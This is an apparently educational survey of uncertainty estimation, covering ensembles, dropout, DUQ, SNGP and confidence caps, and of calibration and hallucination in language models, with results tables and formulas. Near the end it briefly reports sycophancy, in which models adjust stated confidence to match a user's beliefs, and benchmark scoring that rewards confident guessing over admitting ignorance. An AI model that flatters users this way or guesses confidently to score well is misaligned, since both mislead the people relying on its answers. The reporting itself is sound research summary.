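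Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the layers became wider, both for digits and for pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement still separated the two kinds of picture, and did so slightly better in wider networks, so it can remain useful for ranking inputs even when it shrinks. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that uncertainty changes predictably with the size of the model and dataset, but that large datasets typically don't make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

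Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement as the amount by which averaging lowers the loss for predicting the next token. For a model with N weights,

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

with γ between about 0.12 and 0.20 in the families of public models they tested. A model ten times as large therefore has 24% to 37% less disagreement. The errors that all members share shrank faster still, so disagreement accounted for a growing part of the avoidable loss. How fast this part grows is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could achieve. Shared errors remain invisible to an ensemble of any size.

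These results partly address the argument of Abe and colleagues. Most ensembles still had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of weights, but the gap generally narrowed as models grew. On specialized text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where ensemble members disagreed more, some ensembles reached a lower loss than the single model.

### Dropout and other cheaper substitutes

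The compute and memory needed for a deep ensemble grow in proportion to its size. As *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains, each member needs separate training, its own copy of the weights and a forward pass for every prediction. Five independent pretraining runs are rarely affordable for a large language model.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It averages several passes through that network, with random units switched off in each pass. Gal and Ghahramani, who invented the method, interpreted this as approximating an average over the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that interpretation when engineers choose the dropout rate without reference to the data, because a posterior has to depend on the data. In their tests on networks trained on digits, Monte Carlo dropout classified some letters as digits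 with high confidence, and deep ensembles did so less often.

Each dropout pass through a ReLU network gives the prediction of a smaller ReLU network. These smaller networks share most of their weights, so their predictions may differ less than those of separately trained networks.

Language models can also share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models together up to a certain point, then continued training each with the data in a different order. Models that split halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models. Adding a penalty that pushed the models apart raised disagreement but made each model worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

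Members of a LoRA adapter ensemble have even more in common, because they all use the same frozen model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched models about five eighths of the way through training. Their formula predicts that ordinary branches from that point should keep roughly 30% of the disagreement found between independently trained models. Adapters trained from the same point had two to four times less, or about 8% to 15%. Other methods reduce the computation further. *ST-LoRA* (2026) builds an adapter ensemble from a single training run and was competitive with established methods at labelling agricultural images. The method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* trains one adapter, learns how often to switch off each of its components, and averages the predictions from about ten random combinations of them.

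In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested two of these substitutes on MedGemma, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They trained five adapters on one collection of X-rays and tested them on that collection and one from a different site. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model could answer while keeping its error rate at 5%.

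| Method | Accuracy, original site | Accuracy, new site | ECE, new site | Coverage, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 80.6% | 91.4% | 11.1% | 88.5% |
| One adapter with dropout | 80.6% | 91.6% | 10.9% | 88.4% |
| Five adapters, averaged | 85.7% | 72.6% | 7.8% | 23.8% |

Dropout had almost no effect. It switched off only 5% of the units within the small adapter, and the disagreement between passes was 0.0001, against 0.057 between the five adapters. The ensemble had a lower ECE than one adapter at the new site but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling lowered the single adapter's ECE to 3.6% with far less computation than the ensemble.

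The five adapters' accuracy at the new site ranged from 52% to 92%, so the weak members pulled the average down. The single adapter in the table was nearly as good as the best of them, which puts the ensemble at a disadvantage in the comparison. An engineer would not have picked that adapter from the original site's results, since the best adapter there reached 87.2%. Without labelled X-rays from the new site, the engineer could not have reliably known which adapter to trust.

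## Can a network's confidence be tied to its distance from the data?

Engineers can build networks whose confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data, and for some designs they can prove that it falls until every class is given equal probability. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes. An input can be far from every training example and also far from every boundary, and the network's confidence will then be close to 100%. A distance-aware model compares the input with the training data. How well this works depends on whether the distance it measures is relevant to the right answer.

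### Networks built on similarity

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit by comparing the input x with the training examples xᵢ:

zₖ(x) = Σᵢ aₖᵢ exp(−γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The exponential measures how similar the input is to the example. It is 1 when the two are equal and shrinks towards zero as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by γ. Training adjusts the weights aₖᵢ.

The proof by Hein and colleagues that these networks approach an even spread is short. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, so that no similarity exceeds exp(−γr²). The gap between the logits of classes k and l is then at most

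|zₖ − zₗ| ≤ A exp(−γr²)

where A is the largest value of Σᵢ |aₖᵢ − aₗᵢ| for any pair of classes. As r grows, the gap shrinks to zero, and softmax gives equal logits equal probabilities. The proof also shows how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability is between 9% and 11% at distances of 2.64 or more from the data. If training made the weights a hundred times larger, that distance would rise only to 3.40. Larger weights have a bigger effect in a ReLU network, where they make predictions nearly certain at points closer to the data.

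RBF networks are hard to use on photographs, because two pictures of the same dog in different poses can differ in more pixels than a dog and a cat in the same pose. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) note that older similarity-based methods never scaled to such data because they lacked a good similarity function. RBF networks are also hard to train. An exponential is almost flat far from its center, so an example that starts far from the right reference point produces almost no signal for improving the weights.

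### Feature collapse

One remedy is to measure distance between the features a deep network computes from its inputs. But the network may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs of two numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The sign of the first number determines the label, apart from a little noise, so the most accurate classifier ignores the second. It therefore gives the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even though (1, 1000) is far from every training example.

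Whether the classifier should be less confident about (1, 1000) depends on what the second number means. If it is a patient's blood test result, a value of 1,000 is a warning sign. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data can't settle this, because the second number is unrelated to the label in both cases.

Ordinary training encourages feature collapse. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) attribute this to cross-entropy, which pushes the logits to grow. Training enlarges them by stretching the features along the few directions that separate the classes, and the network becomes insensitive to changes in other directions.

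To prevent collapse, the features h(x) must roughly preserve distances between inputs:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

### DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' own method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), is an RBF network that works on features. It keeps one reference point per class, the centroid e_c, and scores class c by

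K_c = exp( −‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in the centroid and σ sets the scale of distance. The highest score determines the answer and serves as the confidence. If the entries differ from the centroid by σ on average (in the root-mean-square sense), the score is 0.61. At 2σ it is 0.14 and at 3σ it is 0.01. The scores don't have to sum to one, so DUQ can give every class a score near zero, which softmax can't do.

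Each centroid is a running average of its class's feature vectors. New examples usually contribute 1% or less at each step, which keeps the centroids from jumping around. To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how strongly the total score responds to small changes in the input, and the penalty pushes its length towards 1. A one-sided penalty, which applies only to large gradients, would still allow a function that gives every input the same output, since its gradient is zero. On two interlocking crescents of points, DUQ was confident only near the data, while versions with a one-sided penalty or no penalty did much worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative because the penalty acts along only one direction at each input, and the features could still collapse in the others.

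DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) report that it did not converge on CIFAR-100, where each class has few examples and the centroids become noisy. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which it attributes to the gradient penalty, and says that replacing the penalty made training work. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead replaces the feature network with one whose design limits how much it can stretch or shrink distances.

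### SNGP's case for distance awareness

The best-known distance-aware model is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty u depends on the input only through its distance from the training data:

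u(x) = v( average of ‖x − x′‖² over training inputs x′ )

where v is a monotonic function.

The average in this definition can be misleading. If half the training inputs are at −10 and half are at 10, the average squared distance is 200 for an input at 10 but only 100 for an input at 0. By this definition, the empty middle is closer to the data than the training inputs themselves are. SNGP itself avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends mainly on the nearest training examples.

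Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a worst-case argument. If any class could be correct in a region without data, the worst possible cross-entropy loss there is −log of the model's smallest class probability. With K classes, that probability can't exceed 1/K, so giving every class equal probability minimizes the worst-case loss. Near the data, the model should use the probabilities it has learned. The best overall prediction averages the learned and equal probabilities, weighted by how likely the input is to come from the training domain. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein used the same formula to cap a ReLU classifier's confidence.

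The argument is pessimistic by design. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that an even spread is not always sensible. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network can reasonably favor "truck" when shown a pickup truck, although pickup trucks are a separate class in CIFAR-100. The argument also doesn't account for trends that continue beyond the data, as in the network that sorts parcels by weight.

### Keeping distances roughly intact

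SNGP limits feature collapse by using the skip connections in networks such as ResNets. A block with a skip connection outputs x + g(x), where g is the part that training adjusts. Suppose that g changes by at most a fraction α of the distance between any two inputs. The copied x preserves that distance, so the block as a whole multiplies it by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Without the skip connection, the distance would still have an upper limit, but it could shrink to zero.

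Engineers enforce the limit with spectral normalization. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen value c, scales the matrix down until the norm equals c. ReLU never increases distances, so limiting the matrices' norms also limits how much g can increase them.

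The limits multiply from block to block, so they soon become loose. With α = 0.1, twelve blocks can change a distance by a factor between 0.28 and 3.1. With α = 0.5, the range is from 0.0002 to 130, and with α = 1 the lower limit is zero. A small α keeps the limits tighter but pushes each block towards copying its input. Liu and colleagues therefore tune c on held-out data and aim to preserve distances only approximately. Preserving them exactly is impossible anyway when there are fewer features than input values.

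### An output layer that returns to zero

SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process, which treats the logits at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. Before training, each logit has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between two inputs' logits is the similarity of their features h and h′, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Each training example shifts the logits of similar inputs towards its own and barely affects those of dissimilar inputs.

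The table shows a simplified case with two classes and a single training example, whose logit has a target of 4 and a noise variance of 0.1. The confidence comes from the same softened logit that Bayesian last layers use.

| Distance from the example | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 0.09 | 97.3% |
| 1 | 2.21 | 0.67 | 87.7% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 60.3% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 50.9% |

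Most of the fall in confidence comes from the drop in the mean logit. If the variance had risen to 1 while the mean stayed at 3.64, confidence would have dropped only to 95.6%. In a Bayesian last layer on ReLU features, by contrast, the mean logit grows with distance, and only a growing variance holds confidence down.

An exact Gaussian process needs a table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of their number. Liu and colleagues avoid this with random features:

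φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b)

The entries of W and b are random and fixed, and D is 1,024. The dot product of two φ vectors approximates the similarity of the original features. The logits are weighted sums of the entries of φ. The weights are trained as usual, and their covariance Σ is computed with a Laplace approximation during the final pass through the data.

To make a prediction, SNGP computes the logits z and the variance v = φᵀΣφ. The 2020 version draws ten sets of logits from a Gaussian with mean z and variance v, then averages their softmax probabilities. The 2022 version avoids sampling by dividing z by √(1 + πv/8), as in the formula for a Bayesian last layer, before applying softmax.

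Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the logits stay within a fixed limit however large the features grow. Far from the data, they still vary slightly around zero. With 1,024 random features, the estimated similarity to a distant example is typically off by about 0.03, so a logit that is 4 near the data would vary by roughly 0.1 around zero far away.

DUE, which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2021, also puts a Gaussian process on top of a spectrally normalized network. Postels and colleagues explain that DUE summarizes the training data with representative "inducing points" instead of random cosines. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, the predictions of a Gaussian process with inducing points did not return to zero away from the data, and depended there on where the points lay. They add that newer versions of the technique may fix this.

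### Accuracy, calibration and detection

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer ResNet. The detection columns show how well each method's uncertainty picked out unfamiliar pictures, where 100% is perfect. The score from random guessing depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, distorted pictures | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Time per picture |
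|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 2.3% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 83.5% | 3.9 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 38.1 ms |
| DUQ | 94.7% | 3.4% | 18.3% | 97.3% | 85.4% | 8.7 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 2.9% | 17.5% | 97.6% | 88.7% | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6.3 ms |

SNGP nearly matched the ensemble's calibration on distorted pictures in a sixth of the time, and it detected unfamiliar pictures better. DUQ detected house numbers well but had worse calibration than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, SNGP lowered the ECE on distorted pictures from 23.9% to 11.7%, while the ensemble's was 13.8%.

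In Liu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the Gaussian process layer worked about as well without spectral normalization as with it, although the table suggests that it needs the normalization to work well. The layer alone had an ECE of 1.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.0% on distorted ones, against 1.7% and 9.9% for full SNGP. It was also about as good at detecting house numbers. On CIFAR-100 the two versions were again almost equal. For these pictures, at least, preserving distances in the hidden layers seems to add little.

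Part of the improvement in calibration may be unrelated to distance. The 2022 version multiplies the variance by a constant fitted on held-out familiar data, and Liu and colleagues note that this works much like temperature scaling. But one constant can't improve how inputs rank by uncertainty, so it doesn't explain the better detection.

SNGP also works on larger tasks. With a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, it lowered the ECE from 3.2% to 1.3% on ordinary images and from 10.3% to 4.5% on distorted ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. An ensemble of ten networks had an ECE of 1.7% on ordinary images and 4.7% on distorted ones, though it was 1.8 points more accurate.

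Spectral normalization was more useful for text. Liu and colleagues trained BERT to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 services, then mixed in requests that belonged to none of them. The ordinary model gave a valid request higher confidence than an invalid one 89.7% of the time. This rose to 94.1% with the Gaussian process layer alone, 96.4% with the ensemble and 96.9% with SNGP. SNGP's ECE was 1.4%, better than the ordinary model's 2.4% and the 7.5% of the Gaussian process layer alone.

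The gain was small where familiar and unfamiliar inputs were very similar. After training on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, the models had to recognize sequences from 60 other classes as unfamiliar. SNGP scored 67.2% and an ordinary network 64.0%, where 50% is chance.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but points out that it can't capture the differences between separately trained networks. An ensemble of SNGP models can capture them, and on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures it had an ECE of 4.2%, less than half that of either a single SNGP model or an ordinary ensemble. But on ordinary ImageNet pictures, an SNGP ensemble had an ECE of 3.9%, three times that of a single SNGP model. Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging the predictions of calibrated networks makes the result underconfident, which could explain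 the higher ECE.

### Two remedies with guarantees

Engineers can keep a ReLU classifier and get low confidence in the limit by adding a component that overrides it far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2020) add a density model, which estimates how common inputs like a given input are in the training data. The less common they are, the more weight the combined prediction gives to equal probabilities for all classes.

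An example shows why this can overcome a ReLU network's certainty. Suppose the density of training inputs is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the density of all other inputs is a wider one with a standard deviation of 3. If both sources are equally common, an input at zero has a 75% chance of coming from the training source, but an input at 3 has only a 5% chance. If a two-class network is 99.9% confident at 3, the combined confidence is 52.6%. Further out, the narrow curve falls so much faster than the wide one that the network's certainty soon has almost no effect.

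The guarantee depends on the density model. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) object that modeling the inputs is harder than classifying them. Hein and colleagues had also warned that complex density models sometimes assign high probability to pictures from other sources.

Rashid and colleagues instead add a class for inputs that belong to none of the others. A plain extra class isn't enough, because its logit grows at the same rate as the rest and another class may win far away. Their method, PreLoad, computes the extra logit from the squares of the features:

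z_extra = Σⱼ wⱼ hⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ > 0

A square eventually outgrows any multiple of the original number. Suppose that a single feature h gives logits of 2h and 0 to two ordinary classes and 0.1h² − 5 to the extra class:

| Feature value | First class | Extra class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.00003% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 0.06% | 99.94% |

Confidence in the first class still rises to almost 100% before the extra class takes over at about 22. The proof guarantees that the extra class takes over in almost every direction in which at least one feature keeps growing, but not that it does so soon. If no feature keeps growing, the ordinary logits stop growing too, and confidence stays below 100%, though possibly only slightly.

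Training determines how far an input must be from the data before the extra class becomes the most probable. Rashid and colleagues train this class on a separate collection of unfamiliar examples, so its behavior on realistic inputs depends on how well that collection represents the inputs the network will receive. They also show on artificial data that a network trained on such examples without the squared term becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data, but highly confident again farther out.

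### Does distance track what matters?

All these methods need a measure of distance, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images is often a poor one. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel changes every pixel, but the picture still shows the same stripes. Text also has the opposite problem, since a small change such as adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

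Liu and colleagues prove that a network that preserves surface distances also preserves meaningful ones to some extent, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much the two kinds of distance disagree. They suggest that engineers can do better by teaching the network which changes matter. AugMix, for example, trains the network on altered copies of each picture with the same label. On distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, it cut an ordinary network's ECE from 15.3% to 3.5%, partly because accuracy also rose, while SNGP without AugMix had an ECE of 9.9%. On CIFAR-100, however, the ordinary network with AugMix had an ECE of 13.1%, compared with 6.0% for SNGP alone.

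Even a good measure of distance may not show whether an answer is right. Postels and colleagues tested this on distorted pictures and simulated street scenes in which the sun set or rain fell. They use "calibration" in an unusual sense, because most of the methods they compared don't output probabilities. The table shows how often a right answer had lower uncertainty than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

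| Method | Distorted CIFAR-10 | Distorted CIFAR-100 | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| Dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
| DUQ | 77.3% | did not converge | did not converge |

SNGP did better than the ordinary network on the distorted pictures but worse than dropout and the ensemble. On the street scenes it was very slightly worse than the ordinary network, though Postels and colleagues describe it as consistently better. A method that scored inputs only by how common their features were did far worse, with 67.3% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on the street scenes. A dark street may look unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to label correctly, so distance alone can be a misleading sign of error. SNGP's probabilities also depend on how clearly the features favor one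 class, which may be why it did better than that method.

These results are compatible with SNGP's low ECE on distorted images, since ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones.

Postels and colleagues also varied how strictly several methods preserved distances, then tested them on rotated digits. Neither DUQ nor SNGP showed a clear benefit from stricter settings. For DUQ, stronger penalties tended to accompany worse rankings (correlation −0.83). Postels and colleagues suspect the problem is that distance is measured between pixel values, which means little for images.

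Choosing a distance measure is even harder for language models that write their own answers. The chatbot test had a fixed list of services, and requests outside it were usually about a different subject. But an unfamiliar question, such as what year a village mayor was born, can be close to the training data in both wording and topic.

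## How confident are language models on unfamiliar questions?

Many language models state over 90% confidence in their answers to unfamiliar questions but are right less than half the time. Much of this overconfidence arises after pretraining, since models that have only learned to predict text are often well calibrated. Some recent models are also well calibrated on certain tests, and several are underconfident on easy questions.

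### Ordinary wording, missing facts

A language model may lack the answer to a question that looks ordinary in wording and topic, such as one about a village mayor's birth year. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such questions, which need knowledge the model did not gain in pretraining, from prompts that are unlike the model's fine-tuning examples. The model tends to answer the ordinary-looking questions with plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, and to respond to the other prompts with nonsense.

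Kang and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a question is by how badly the pretrained model answers it. For a trivia question, they show the model a few solved examples, sample 12 answers and count the wrong ones. By this measure, the same question can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. The count can't distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it learned wrongly, such as a common misconception.

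### Three kinds of confidence

Token probability works well as a measure of confidence when a single token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways, and its probability is split among them. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 25%, "The capital is Paris" 15% and "Rome" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, but the three that mean Paris add up to 90%.

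Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a language model's confidence by sampling many answers to the same question. A second model reduces each answer to a short form, and the confidence is the share of samples with the most common meaning.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a mixed method called P(True) in 2022. The researcher asks the model whether a given answer is correct and reads off the probability of the token "true".

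Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date looks like a fact on its own, and only their disagreement shows that the model was guessing. The probabilities a model states may not reflect its internal probabilities at all. According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure, but its token probabilities for heads and tails don't match it.

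Another way to measure agreement is to rephrase the question. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) gave models statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", along with versions naming other countries, and turned the statements' probabilities into a confidence for each country. They then averaged the confidence over five phrasings, counting zero for any phrasing that led to a different answer. If four phrasings give the same answer with 90% confidence and the fifth gives a different one, the average is 72%. Averaging reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.3 to 5.3 points for Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, and from 11.4 to 3.4 points for Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model with 9 billion. The models chose from a fixed list of answers, so the test doesn't cover answers they would write themselves.

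### Why pretraining favors calibration

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy on a large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues explain why this favors calibration. For example, a model might give 70% of its total probability to responses whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, while those responses make up only 60% of the text it learns from. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up, would lower the loss. The loss changes at a rate equal to the size of the mismatch, δ, which is 0.10 here. The loss can be at a minimum only if δ is zero, so any model flexible enough to learn this simple correction should end up with a small δ. A small δ is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

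Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from strings of text to meanings. Suppose 70% of a model's samples give the same answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from that answer would lower the loss. But because the model produces one token at a time, it can make this correction only if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first token.

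Nakkiran and colleagues tested a prediction of this theory on models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, using four sets of questions. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first, presumably because a model can't predict where a long chain of reasoning will end. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated in any format. Only one of the theory's three steps has a complete proof, and the researchers prove weaker versions of the other two.

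### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Good calibration does not prevent hallucination. Suppose training text that mentions a person's birthday nearly always includes a date and rarely includes "I don't know". A model that imitates this text will also give a date for a person who does not appear in its training data. If it assigns equal probability to 365 dates, each gets about 0.3%, which is perfectly calibrated. But a date sampled from that distribution will still be wrong 364 times out of 365.

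Kalai and colleagues make this general by comparing two tasks: producing a valid response and judging whether a given response is valid. A language model can act as a judge by accepting any response to which it gives more than a threshold probability. They test this judge on an equal mix of valid responses and random false ones, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

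where |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of false ones. For a birthday that never appears in training, a judge can do little better than chance, so its misjudgment rate is close to one half. With hundreds of false dates and a small δ, the model's error rate must then be close to 100%.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. An old estimate by Alan Turing says that the share of examples seen exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next example will be new. Let s be the share of N training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer. If answers follow no pattern, then with at least 99% probability,

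error rate ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of false answers that any question has. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the model must err at least 18% of the time.

The theorem allows some systems to avoid hallucination. A database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" makes no errors. It has a large δ because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in ordinary text, but that kind of miscalibration is harmless. Later training could in principle make a model behave more like this database.

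Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. They propose telling models how heavily a test penalizes wrong answers.

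This argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would state high confidence in the guess. A model could answer every question and add that it is 5% sure without losing any points.

### What later training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and hold conversations, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained a well-known early sign that this training can harm calibration. Its plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not after.

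Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six open models from three families. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The table gives averages over the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 39.3% |
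| Instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 19.3% | 27.2% | 54.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0% | 28.8% | 60.8% |

Instruction tuning caused most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format added a little. The last two columns come from asking the models about each of the four options separately, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A model that stated 85% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 60%, roughly the same as the tuned models.

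Models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user had supplied it. The difference averaged 15.8 points for P(True) and 18.1 points for stated percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered the ECE, but in a test where most answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence would also lower the ECE.

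Researchers have proposed several causes for this damage to calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right. Training on human preferences can also concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that may be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds sycophancy, in which models adjust their confidence to match a user's beliefs. The effect extends across languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that tuning on widely used languages improved accuracy little or not at all and left models miscalibrated. Label smoothing, which also restrains confidence in image classifiers, reduced the miscalibration.

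The kind of training also affects when a model's confidence is informative. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training one Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for each right answer. In distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities. Confidence here measures how strongly the model's probability concentrates on a few next tokens. The second column shows how often the model was more confident, before any reasoning, on a problem it could solve than on one it couldn't. Chance is 50%. The last two columns give the accuracy of a vote among many sampled solutions.

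| Further training | Solvable problem ranked higher | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.6% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 64.4% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it would fail. Its confidence over the completed solutions was the most useful measure. These results concern ranking rather than calibration, and they come from solving mathematics problems, so they may not apply to recalling facts.

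Reinforcement learning can reward good calibration directly, but it can adjust only the confidence levels that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that the stated confidence of reasoning models clusters on a few high values and stays there throughout such training. A model that almost never states 30% can rarely be rewarded for doing so. When they first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to use a wider range of numbers, calibration error fell with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same.

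### Where the default answer comes from

Kang and colleagues explain what a fine-tuned model does when it has no knowledge to draw on. During fine-tuning, some examples ask for facts that the model never learned. It struggles to fit the right answer to each of these, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually receive. The best such "blind guess" is

P* = the distribution P that minimizes Σ loss(P, sᵢ)

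where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and sᵢ is the target or reward for each. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on P* whenever a new question is unfamiliar. Image classifiers similarly drift towards a constant prediction on strange inputs, but theirs reflects the whole training set.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Within each dataset, they kept the other training details the same and changed only the target answers:

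| Dataset | Targets in fine-tuning | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letters A to D equally common throughout | Approaches 25% for each letter |
| MMLU | Half B and half C for unfamiliar examples | Approaches 50% for B and 50% for C |
| TriviaQA | Right answer for every example | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" for unfamiliar examples | More and more "I don't know" |
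| TriviaQA | "I don't know" for as many examples, regardless of familiarity | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar questions |

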